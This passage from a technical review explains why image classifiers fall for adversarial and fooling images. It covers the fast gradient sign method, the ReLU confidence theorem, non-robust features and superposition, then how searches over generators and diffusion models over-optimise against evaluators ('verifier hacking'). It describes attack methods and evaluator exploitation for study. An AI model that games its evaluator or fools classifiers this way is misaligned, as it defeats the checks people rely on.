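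A generative model might resist such images better, because it also estimates how likely an image is, and a program could discount the confidence for very unlikely images. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this in 2015, because the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet. But in two later studies, generative models gave high probability to inputs unlike those they were supposed to model (cited in Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*).

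### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain small-perturbation examples by the sheer number of pixels. In a linear classifier, the lead of one class over another is

lead = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_n·x_n + b

Here x_1 to x_n are the pixel values, each w is the difference between the two classes' weights for that value, and b is a constant. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε does best to raise every value with a positive weight and lower every value with a negative one. Each change then adds ε times the size of its weight, so the total is

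increase in lead = ε·m·n

where m is the average size of a weight.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, and every value changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in the direction that increases a class's lead. The lead then grows by 5.9, which with two classes raises the confidence in that class from 1% to 79%. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the lead by only about 0.015 if all the weights were the same size.

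For the same reason, training on random noise gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network that misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. When they added noise to the training images, it misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers keep deep networks close to linear because such networks are easier to train. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the training penalty. If a network's outputs curved sharply, this single step should often fail. They set ε to a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves digits readable. The error rate of a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence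 of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

The same sum explains fooling images even more easily, because ε has no limit. Suppose the search starts from a mid-grey image and can make each value fully dark or fully bright. With the weights above, the lead could grow by about 753. A lead of 9.2 gives 99.99% confidence over one rival, so changing about 1.2% of the values would be enough. This may partly explain why the hill climb of Gupta and colleagues could fool three networks with scattered dots.

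A linear classifier gives its highest score to the image in which each pixel is black or white according to the sign of its weight. Goodfellow and colleagues show this pattern for 3s and 7s, and note that people would not readily connect it with either digit. If the drawing agent could have set each pixel separately, it would probably have drawn a pattern like this for logistic regression instead of a clear 3.

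However, more pixels alone do not make a classifier vulnerable. If we replace each pixel with four identical copies, a classifier can divide its weights by four and give the same scores. The product ε·m·n then stays the same, because n is four times larger and m is four times smaller. So we still need to know why training leaves large weights on patterns that hardly occur in real images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also point out, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, that attacks with many small steps work better than attacks with one large step, which suggests that the curvature of the network's outputs matters too.

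### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues prove that a large family of networks becomes almost certain about inputs far enough from the training data. The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It goes as follows:

1. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive output, every class score is a linear function of the pixels. The network therefore divides the input space into regions with flat sides, and the scores are linear within each region.
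2. Take an image x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. The input moves along a ray, a straight line outwards from the all-zero image.
3. A straight line that leaves one of these regions cannot enter it again, because the regions are convex. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
4. From there on, each class's score is a straight line, s_k·α + c_k. The class with the steepest slope takes the lead, and its lead grows without limit.
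5. Softmax turns an unlimited lead into a confidence that approaches 1.

Suppose two classes have equal scores at the start of the ray, and the slopes of their scores differ by 0.01 per unit of distance. At a distance of 100, the higher score leads by 1 and the confidence is 0.73. At a distance of 1,000, it leads by 10 and the confidence is 1/(1 + e^−10), or about 0.99995.

The theorem holds for almost every direction. It requires only that no two classes have identical weights within a region, and Hein and colleagues think identical weights would hardly ever occur in a trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only moves the effect farther away. With a constant of 10, confidence reaches 0.99995 at a distance of 10,000 instead.

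Some classifiers, such as radial basis function (RBF) networks, don't behave like this. In an RBF network, each training example adds to the scores of nearby inputs, and its effect fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so softmax gives each class about the same probability.

But pixel values are bounded, as Hein and colleagues point out. If they run from 0 to 1, no colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can be more than 388 away from the all-black image, so no valid image is at the distance of 1,000 used in the example. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any fooling image exists within the valid range. It also doesn't determine which class gets the high confidence along a given ray, whereas a search usually has a target class.

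Hein and colleagues tested networks on noise images and got the results below. The first two columns give the network's highest confidence in any class, averaged over smoothed noise images, before and after a gradient search that could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. The third column gives the median factor α by which they had to scale up unsmoothed noise to reach 99.9% confidence. The last column gives the share of these scaled images that still got over 95% confidence after clipping to valid pixel values. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

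| Training data | Noise | Noise after search | Median α | Over 95% after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.463 | 1.000 | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 0.720 | 1.000 | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The clipped images are valid and still get high confidence, but clipping moves them off the ray, so the theorem does not explain the last column. At an α of 8.1, nearly 90% of the values would hit the upper limit, leaving a mostly white image with specks. The second column is more relevant to fooling images because a search close to ordinary noise always found an image with near-certain confidence.

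Vision transformers are another reason not to rely on the theorem too much. Their attention layers multiply signals, so their scores are not made of linear pieces and the proof does not apply. Yet the vision transformer that Gupta and colleagues tested was the easiest of their three networks to fool with pixels.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the training data. This fixes the problem in the theorem, but the network could still have high confidence nearer to the data, where the fooling images are.

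### Features that predict labels but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks have often learned something useful from the patterns that fool them, which neither the linear explanation nor the ReLU theorem requires. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, shifted to average zero over the dataset. With labels y of +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if this average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst allowed small change to every image.

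A useful feature can fail this second test. Suppose a faint texture averages +0.3 in photographs of cats and −0.3 in photographs of dogs, but an invisible change to the image can shift it by 1. The texture helps classify ordinary photographs, so a classifier will learn to use it, but an attacker can reverse it. People don't notice the texture, so the change looks meaningless to them.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong:

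1. Take a photograph, for example of a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the photograph slightly so that an ordinary trained classifier labels it "cat". To people, it still shows a dog.
3. Add the changed photograph to a new training set with the label "cat".
4. Repeat for the whole dataset, then train a new classifier on the result.
5. Test the new classifier on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

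The new classifier classified ordinary photographs with good accuracy. If the changes only exploited accidents of the original classifier, the new one should have learned nothing about real cats. In one version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels at random, so the visible animals gave no information about them. In another, they gave each class its own fixed wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible animals would have got the test photographs wrong.

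This is strong evidence that at least some adversarial changes contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class. It also explains why one attack often works on several networks, since networks trained on similar data will learn similar patterns. But Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be other causes. They cite another researcher's adversarial examples, which do not exploit useful features and from which a new network cannot learn to classify real images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful. The non-robust datasets come from supervised models, so good results on them may partly reflect how such models learn.

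### Errors close to almost every point

Real images make it hard to separate faults in the data from faults in the network. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem with an artificial task that has an exact solution. The inputs are points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier has to classify each point by sphere, which its distance from the centre always determines.

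*Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) summarises the result. In more than about 60 dimensions, optimisation could find points on the spheres that a trained network confidently misclassified, even if the network correctly classified every point in a huge validation set.

This can happen when a classifier ignores some of the coordinates, as in an attack that *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes. Suppose the points have 500 coordinates, but the classifier measures length using only 400 of them and answers "outer" if this partial length is above 1.03. It is always right about the inner sphere, where no partial length exceeds 1. On the outer sphere, the partial length is typically about 1.16, and fewer than one random point in 100 million falls below 1.03. But a search can take a typical outer point, shrink the 400 coordinates by about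 11% and enlarge the other 100 by about 36%. The point stays on the outer sphere and moves only 0.25, less than the gap between the spheres, but the classifier now answers "inner".

A theorem about spheres makes the argument general. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) explains that errors covering a given share of a sphere lie close to the fewest other points when they form a single round cap. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, half of all points lie within about 1.41 of a cap that covers a millionth of the surface. In 500 dimensions, this distance is only about 0.21, because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near any equator we choose. Errors that cover the same share in any other arrangement are at least as close to half of the points.

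The theorem explains why rare errors can be close to most inputs, but not why a network makes any errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that gives a nearly perfect classifier for the spheres, even under attack, so high dimension does not make the errors inevitable. Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the distances could be very different for them. The experiment is most useful as a counterexample to the idea that adversarial inputs must be unlike the training data, because its adversarial points lie on the same spheres as the training points.

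### Features that share the same neurons

Two recent studies look for the cause in how networks store features. A network can represent a feature, such as fur or stripes, as a direction in the space of its neurons' outputs. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more features if their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

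a_j + the sum of a_i·(v_i·v_j) over all other features i

Here a_i is the strength of feature i, and v_i·v_j is the overlap between the directions of features i and j. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the sum stays small. But if 200 other features each overlap with "meerkat" by 0.05, raising the strength of each by 0.1 raises the meerkat reading by 1. This is the linear explanation again, with features in place of pixels, and it suggests why training would leave a network sensitive to unrelated patterns.

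Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether overlap between features makes networks vulnerable to attack. They used small networks whose task was to find the class with the most evidence in the input, with a narrow middle layer that forced the classes to overlap. The overlaps predict which change to the input should be most effective, and attacks found by gradient search matched this prediction closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When the middle layer was wide enough to keep the classes apart, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

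That clearly shows that superposition can cause adversarial examples, at least in a toy network. But a network with a wide enough layer can also compute the right answer exactly, which leaves an attacker almost nothing to exploit. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not necessary.

These results also help explain why attacks transfer between networks. Separately trained networks arranged their features differently when the inputs for different classes were independent, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

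The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had two numbers to represent ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted how attacks affected the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. When it had ten numbers, the correlation was only 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Overlap in the final layer therefore explains little about those attacks, though features may overlap in earlier layers. In networks without the narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights compressed the representation and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

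Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* and suggest that superposition may be the main cause. In their toy networks, more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In their reinterpretation of the mislabelled-photograph experiment, a new network can learn from the altered photographs because the changes contain overlapping combinations of useful features.

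The evidence from real networks is indirect because the researchers had no way to change the amount of superposition in them. Instead, they counted the active features in ResNet18 using sparse autoencoders, which try to separate overlapping features. In the network's last stage, images from a many-step attack activated 2.8 times as many features as the originals, while a one-step attack raised the count by only 2%. Superposition predicts the larger increase, but unusual images might activate more features for other reasons.

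### The dimension of confident regions

Salvatore and colleagues set out to measure the regions that classifiers assign to each class with high confidence. For each class, they started from many images of random noise and used gradients to change each one until the confidence passed a threshold, usually 0.9. They then measured how many directions the finished images varied in, using the participation ratio

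d = (λ_1 + … + λ_D)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_D²)

D is the number of values in an image, and λ_1 to λ_D are the variances of the images along D perpendicular directions. d ranges from 1, when the images vary in only one direction, to D, when they vary equally in all directions. The table compares the results with those for photographs of the same kinds of class.

| Model | Values per image | Dimension of confident images | Dimension of photographs |
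|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | About 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | About 20 |

The threshold was 0.8 for ResNet-50 and a similarity of 0.6 for CLIP, which is about twice what a photograph usually gets for a simple caption. Salvatore and colleagues also tried a caption of random letters, and the dimension was about the same as for "a photo of a bedroom". So CLIP can give very high scores even when the caption describes nothing.

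They argue that regions with so many dimensions come close to every image, which would explain small-perturbation examples. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two random values differ by 1/6 on average when squared. A flat region with d dimensions can match an image in d directions but not in the other D − d, which leaves an average squared distance of at least

(D − d)/6

For CIFAR-10, this is about 509 if d is 20 but only 2 if d is 3,060. The squared distance between two random images averages 512. The full formula adds a term for regions that are too small to reach the image.

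But the starting points may account for much of the measured dimension. Random noise already varies almost equally in every direction, so if the search barely changes it, the finished images will also vary that way. Salvatore and colleagues report that the finished images for ordinary networks are effectively white noise. A region can also have a high dimension but a small volume, since even a tiny ball extends in every direction. Salvatore and colleagues write that a region with 3,060 dimensions fills nearly all of image space, but this can't be true of all ten classes, because a classifier can't assign over 0.9 confidence to two classes for the same image. The figures for photographs probably understate the range of images people can recognise, since people also recognise cats in drawings and cartoons.

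The experiment still shows that, for ordinary networks, almost any noise image is close to one that the network confidently assigns to whichever class is the target. Searches that started from photographs and targeted "truck" needed slightly smaller changes than those that started from noise.

Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the confident regions of more attack-resistant networks had fewer dimensions and were further from random noise. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish that dimension is the cause, because training against attacks could separately reduce the dimension and increase the resistance. The distance to a confident region is also nearly a measure of resistance itself.

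### Which explanations fit fooling images

| Explanation | Small-perturbation examples | Fooling images |
|---|---|---|
| Classes own unused space | Doesn't explain why the boundary is so close | Explains the label |
| Small changes add up | Fits | Fits, including the high confidence |
| ReLU theorem | Doesn't apply | Proven only far outside the pixel range |
| Non-robust features | Fits, with direct evidence | May fit images that transfer |
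| Errors on spheres | Fits, if the network makes some errors | Doesn't apply |
| Superposition | Fits in toy networks | Plausible but untested |
| Dimension of confident regions | Fits, but the cause is unclear | Shows that they are easy to reach from noise |

The best explanation of fooling images is that a classifier's scores are nearly linear and ordinary training does nothing to lower them on images that show none of the classes. The classifier still labels these images, and a search can raise their scores a long way by combining many small changes.

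Non-robust features may explain some fooling images too, since a search could put the same hidden patterns on a blank canvas. If so, the images should often fool other networks trained on similar data. Many of the evolved pattern images did, but perhaps because of features that people can see. The dot images that fooled CLIP hardly ever fooled other networks, so they probably exploit quirks of one network rather than patterns in the data.

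Superposition could explain why some fooling images transfer between networks and others don't, since transfer would depend on whether the networks arrange their features alike. Stevinson and colleagues note that an attacker can activate features in combinations that never occur in natural data, which would describe many fooling images well. But they, like Gorton and Lewis, tested only small changes to existing inputs.

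Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a model that covers both small-perturbation examples and fooling images found from noise. In this model, all natural images lie on a thin sheet in image space. The class boundary runs close to the sheet and bends slightly to pass below some images and above others. On either side of the sheet are vast regions of "pseudo-images" that the network labels as cats or guacamole, although they look like neither. A small step off the sheet crosses the boundary and gives a small-perturbation example. A search that starts from noise is already far from the sheet, so it can find a fooling image without going near a natural one. The model is incomplete, because in the spheres experiment the search found errors on the spheres themselves, where the data lie.

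None of these explanations predicts which networks will be hardest to fool. ResNet-50 was harder to fool with long evolutionary searches than AlexNet or the vision transformer, and nobody seems to have explained why.

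## Search restricted to images a generator can produce

Ordinary training doesn't lower a classifier's scores on static and scribble, so one remedy is to keep such images out of the search with an image prior, a model of which images are likely to occur. Early priors were simple rules, such as blurring the image slightly after each step. A generator can be a much better prior because it has learned from photographs. The search then changes the generator's input, a list of numbers called a code, instead of the pixels.

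### Optimising a generator's input

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) searched a generator's codes to see what each neuron in a classifier had learned to detect. The group included all three researchers who had evolved the fooling images.

The generator reverses part of a classifier called CaffeNet. CaffeNet's sixth layer condenses a photograph into 4,096 numbers, and the generator rebuilds the photograph from them. It was trained to produce images that were close to the original, both in their pixels and in CaffeNet's features, and that a second network could not distinguish from real photographs.

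To make an image for class c, Nguyen and colleagues used gradients to find the code y that maximises

S_c(G(y)) − 0.005·‖y‖

Here G(y) is the generator's image and S_c is the classifier's raw score for the class. The second term slightly penalizes large codes. The search also clipped each number in the code to a range based on the values that real photographs produce. Clipping improved the images substantially, so the generator alone was not enough to keep the search near natural pictures.

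The resulting candles, lipsticks and table lamps look almost like photographs, and many show a whole object. This is evidence against the group's earlier conclusion that classifiers mostly ignore the overall structure of objects. But the structure could have come from the generator, so the group trained three new classifiers, each on the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and an altered copy of each class. The images in the altered classes were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order for the first classifier, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator, the search produced cut-up objects, odd colours and washed-out details for the altered classes, and often coherent, natural-looking images for the ordinary ones.

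This is good evidence that the images reflect what the classifier has learned. It also means the generator can draw cut-up objects in the wrong colours, so using it does not limit the search to natural images.

The generator seems to supply much of the realism. Nguyen and colleagues trained one classifier on only a tenth of ImageNet, and it labelled 20.2% of new photographs correctly. The search still produced recognisable images for it, though they were worse than those for a classifier with 57.4% accuracy. A recognisable result is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator is accurate.

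A planner would also need the score to identify the better images among those the generator can produce. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its image was. They chose the search settings, such as the number of steps, by judging the resulting images by eye, which a planner with only the classifier's score could not do.

The choice of generator also matters. The images were best for CaffeNet, the network that the generator reverses, worse for GoogLeNet and worst for ResNet-50, although the latter two classify photographs more accurately. The generator may suit CaffeNet's features better than theirs, or the gradients may weaken in deeper networks. Restricting search to a generator's images also doesn't prevent every attack on the evaluator. Freiberger and colleagues, for example, fooled CLIP by searching through a generator's settings.

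### Weighing the score against the prior

The 2016 method treats nearly all the images that the generator can produce as equally acceptable. A more careful approach also uses how likely the generator is to produce each one. It aims at the distribution

p(x)·exp(λ·r(x)) / Z

Here p(x) is the probability that the generator produces image x, r(x) is the evaluator's score, and λ is the weight on the score. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add to one. If λ is zero, the distribution is the generator's own. As λ grows, images with high scores make up a larger share of the distribution.

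Suppose a generator can produce only two images. It produces a clear picture of a meerkat 99.9% of the time and a scribble 0.1% of the time. The classifier's confidence in "meerkat" is 0.90 for the picture and 1.00 for the scribble. If r is this confidence, the odds of the scribble against the picture are

(0.001/0.999)·exp(0.1·λ)

| λ | Probability of the scribble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.27% |
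| 50 | 12.9% |
| 100 | 95.7% |
| 200 | 99.9998% |

The two images are equally likely when λ is about 69. At higher weights, the scribble's 0.1 lead in score outweighs its low probability under the generator. An image that has exactly zero probability under the generator keeps zero probability at any finite λ, but most generators give at least a little probability to a very wide range of images.

Sampling from this distribution differs from searching for its maximum. At λ = 50, a sampler returns the scribble about once in eight tries, while a search for the most probable image always returns the meerkat. At λ = 100, the search always returns the scribble, while the sampler still returns the meerkat about 4% of the time. A search that maximizes the score alone ignores p(x), so it returns the scribble at any λ.

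The scale of r matters as much as λ. If r is the logarithm of the confidence and λ is 1, then exp(λ·r(x)) is the confidence. The distribution is then p(x) times the class probability. By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution of images of that class if both models are right. A confidence cannot exceed 1, so the scribble gains only a factor of 1.00/0.90, or about 1.11, over the meerkat.

Even this distribution contains errors if the classifier misjudges some images that the generator does produce. Suppose one in 1,000 of the generator's images shows a meerkat, and one in 10,000 shows something else that the classifier is certain is a meerkat. If the classifier is also certain about the real meerkats, one in 11 images from a perfect sampler will be wrong. The error rate depends on how common the false meerkats are compared with the real ones, so it will tend to be highest for subjects that the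 generator rarely produces.

### Tree search over a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps. It learns to do this from photographs with different amounts of noise added. In many versions, each step includes a random choice, so the same half-finished image can lead to many finished ones. The possible images therefore form a tree, with pure noise at the root and finished images at the ends of the branches. A search can use an evaluator to decide which branches to explore.

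Most evaluators can score only finished images, so many methods use the diffusion model to predict the finished image in one step and score that prediction. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) tested this shortcut on simple two-dimensional data. The predictions were fairly accurate when little noise remained but essentially random near the start, when the choice of branch most affects the result.

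The method uses Monte Carlo tree search to estimate the value of a half-finished image from the finished images it leads to. It follows the same four steps as the drawing agent but carries them out differently. During selection, it picks each child with probability proportional to exp(λ·v), where v is the child's estimated value. The diffusion model generates each new child, then removes the remaining noise to complete the rollout. The method then adds the whole path to the tree.

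The evaluator therefore scores complete and mostly plausible images, whereas the drawing agent's classifier scored scribbles. In the image experiments, a node with N visits could have about 2·N^0.8 children. This limit exceeds N until N reaches 32, so at the steps where the tree could branch, roughly the first 30 visits to a node each added a new child.

A node's value is a "soft" average of the scores r of the finished images below it:

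v = (1/λ)·log(average of exp(λ·r))

The soft average gives high scores more weight than an ordinary average does, but it still depends on how often they occur. Suppose every image below node A scores 4, while below node B one image in 1,000 scores 10 and the rest score 0. With λ = 1, A's value is 4 and B's is about 3.1, so the search ranks A higher, although the best single image is below B. With λ = 2, B's value rises to about 6.5 and the search ranks B higher. The soft average therefore protects against rare images with extreme scores only if λ is small enough.

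Jain and colleagues prove that, with unlimited rollouts and a bounded score, this method samples exactly from the score-weighted distribution. They also describe a version for finding a single good image. This version keeps the soft values but, much like ordinary tree search, always moves to the child whose value plus exploration bonus is highest. It therefore looks for a part of the tree with a large share of the weighted distribution and then for the best image in that part, rather than for the highest score anywhere.

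### Realism and confidence in class-conditional images

Jain and colleagues tested the sampler on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For both, the diffusion model generated images without regard to class, and a separate classifier scored them by the logarithm of its confidence in the target class. They allowed each method a million runs of the diffusion model and compared 5,000 samples per class with real images of that class.

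The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the generated images are from the real ones in a network's features, so lower is better. The values in the confidence column are converted back from the reported average log confidence.

| Method | FID | Typical confidence | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 0.486 | 99.8% | 0.551 |
| TDS | 0.487 | 95.5% | 0.469 |
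| SMC | 0.313 | 90.3% | 0.487 |
| DAS | 0.241 | 55.8% | 0.530 |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | 0.195 | 73.7% | 0.542 |

DPS follows the classifier's gradient while it removes the noise. SMC keeps a population of images and regularly replaces the unpromising ones with copies of the promising ones. TDS and DAS combine the two ideas, and DAS gradually increases the weight of the classifier's score.

The three methods that reached the highest classifier confidence had the worst FIDs. The images from TDS and SMC were too alike, which raises FID even if each image is good. DPS produced the most diverse images, but Jain and colleagues report that these images often lay outside what the diffusion model would normally produce. A gradient can push the image outside that range at every step, so using a diffusion model does not by itself guarantee plausible images.

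The tree sampler's lead over DAS is modest given that the FIDs of both varied by about 0.04 between classes. Jain and colleagues suggest that the classifier, which was only about 85% accurate, gave a noisy signal. On single digits, where the classifier was nearly perfect, the lead was clearer, with an FID of 0.014 against 0.039 for DAS. Confidence was also less misleading on digits, because DPS had both the worst FID and the lowest confidence, about 72%.

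Jain and colleagues tested the search version of their method with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, on 45 prompts naming common animals. The evaluator was an aesthetic score, which predicts how people would rate an image's looks but doesn't measure whether it shows the right animal. SMC reached the highest scores, but with severe over-optimisation on every prompt. Their own search scored lower but produced images that matched the prompts. They credit the soft values, which give little weight to a spike in the score among images that the generator rarely produces.

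That explanation is plausible, but the two methods may have used different values of λ. SMC used λ = 10 in these runs, whereas Jain and colleagues use λ = 1 for their own method unless they say otherwise, and they give no other value for these pictures. SMC may have over-optimised partly because its λ put more weight on the score. Running both methods at the same λ would show how much the tree contributed.

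In another experiment, the search generated short texts, with a grammar classifier as evaluator. It worked best in the limit of infinite λ, where a node's value is the highest score below it and the protection that soft values provide is lost. Its texts scored higher than those from SMC and were more varied. However, Jain and colleagues had picked this classifier because it was harder to exploit than the alternatives, so a good evaluator may matter more than a cautious search.

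### What gets worse when one score rises

A simpler search draws several starting noises, uses the diffusion model to generate an image from each, and keeps the image with the highest score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this random search and compares it with two local searches. One repeatedly makes small changes to the best starting noise found so far. The other adds noise back to half-finished images, removes it again and keeps the best results.

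Random search has no λ, but the number of candidates has a similar effect. A larger search weakens the protection that the generator provides. In the two-image example, the search picks the scribble whenever it is among the candidates, which happens about 9% of the time with 96 candidates and more than 99% of the time with 5,000.

On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues gave the diffusion model a class to draw and kept the images with the highest scores for that class from CLIP or DINO. The chosen images also did better on the Inception Score, which uses the Inception-v3 classifier. This suggests the search did more than exploit quirks of CLIP or DINO, because doing only that would probably not have improved a score from a different network. But the images became more alike as the search grew, because a classifier scores each image separately and variety doesn't raise the score. Ma and colleagues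 call this "verifier hacking", where "verifier" is their word for an evaluator. The local searches lost less variety because they stayed near their starting points.

They then tried several evaluators on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, using the 200 prompts in the DrawBench test set. The search budget allowed about 96 candidates per prompt. The aesthetic score doesn't depend on the prompt, the CLIP score measures how well the picture matches the prompt, and ImageReward was trained on people's ratings and rankings. The last column is an average rating out of 100 from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that can also read images.

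| Score used in random search | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward | Gemini rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIP | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Raising either the aesthetic score or the CLIP score lowered the other. Ma and colleagues explain that the aesthetic score often favours highly stylised pictures that depart from the prompt, while CLIP favours a match with the prompt over visual quality. The losses were only 2 or 3%, and Gemini's rating rose in every case. They argue that the losses stay small because every candidate is an ordinary output of the diffusion model, whereas retraining a model to raise the same scores can make its images all take on a single high-scoring style.

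These results support using a generator, at least for small searches. A kind of image that the generator produces once in 100,000 tries will almost never appear among 96 candidates. The results are little evidence about much larger searches, which would reach such images more often. The judge was also a model, Gemini, rather than a group of people, so it may share some of the evaluators' preferences.

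The losses were larger on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether a picture matches the colours, textures and arrangement described in the prompt. Searching with the aesthetic score cut the texture result from 0.629 to 0.583, about 7%, and slightly lowered the colour and shape results. Searching with ImageReward improved all six categories. It also beat searching with the average rank, which includes the aesthetic score. Combining evaluators therefore helps only if each one measures something the task needs.

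*Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) also warns that the images its search finds could serve as adversarial examples against the evaluator, and suggests training a better evaluator on them. *Inference-Time Scaling in Diffusion Models through Iterative Partial Refinement* uses no separate evaluator. It adds noise to some regions of a finished image and regenerates them to fit the rest. This avoids exploiting an evaluator, but it can't steer the image towards a goal that only an evaluator can measure.

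### Misclassified images inside the generator's range

A generator helps a planner only if the evaluator is reliable on the images the generator can produce. In *ATLAS-AL*, Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026) searched such images for classifier errors. For ImageNet, they used BigGAN-256, which takes a class and a random code and produces a 256-by-256-pixel image of that class. They kept the codes within a limited range around the average, set the generator to one class, such as stingray, and looked for codes whose images a classifier would assign to another class, such as great white shark.

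The score for an image is the classifier's raw score for the target class minus its highest raw score for any other class. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two confidences, so the search can compute it from the confidences alone, without the network's weights. An image counts as a success if the difference is at least zero.

ATLAS-AL tries to map the whole region of codes that lead to errors, whereas most attacks stop at one error or keep returning to the same few. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at untried codes and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A second model corrects its predictions. The search then uses some queries where the predicted score is near zero, to find the edge of the region, and others where the models predict errors, to collect varied examples. It refits the models as results come in.

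Gibson and colleagues gave each method 650 queries for each of 20 pairs of classes. The table shows the share of pairs for which each method found at least one misclassified image. NES, SignHunter and BayesOpt are earlier black-box attacks. The adversarially trained classifiers were trained on small-perturbation examples as well as ordinary photographs.

| Classifier | ATLAS-AL | NES | SignHunter | BayesOpt | Random codes |
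|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 85% | 90% | 95% | 90% | 60% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 100% | 85% | 85% | 100% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95% | 65% | 100% | 95% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 85% |

On MNIST, ATLAS-AL succeeded for 95% of pairs. It usually found fewer misclassified images than NES or SignHunter, but it covered a wider range of scores on four of the five classifiers, and its images were less tightly clustered than SignHunter's. The 85% and 100% success rates on ImageNet differ by only three pairs of classes, so they are not good evidence that adversarial training made the classifier easier to fool, but they do show that the training did not remove the errors.

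The random codes produced an average of 18.9 misclassified images in 650 tries on the standard ImageNet classifier, or about 3%. The number varied widely between pairs, and for 40% of pairs there were none. But for some pairs, even a planner that drew a few hundred ordinary images from BigGAN and kept the one with the highest score could easily end up with a misclassified one.

Gibson and colleagues show images from other classes that the adversarially trained ImageNet classifier labelled "goldfish". Many are orange or gold, with strong contrast and long, curved shapes, some of which look like flower petals, feathers or parts of birds. The classifier may accept a petal or feather in place of a fin when enough other goldfish features are present. The stingrays that a classifier labelled "great white shark" were all in open water, so it may have relied more on the sea than on the shape of a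 shark.

These readings fit what people saw in the evolved images, where the classifier often responded to a single colour or texture. But Gibson and colleagues interpreted the images themselves and did not test their readings, for example by painting over the petals and checking whether the goldfish score fell. They also don't report having independent viewers check that each image showed the class the generator was told to draw. BigGAN sometimes produces distorted pictures, so some of the "errors" could be images that people couldn't classify either.

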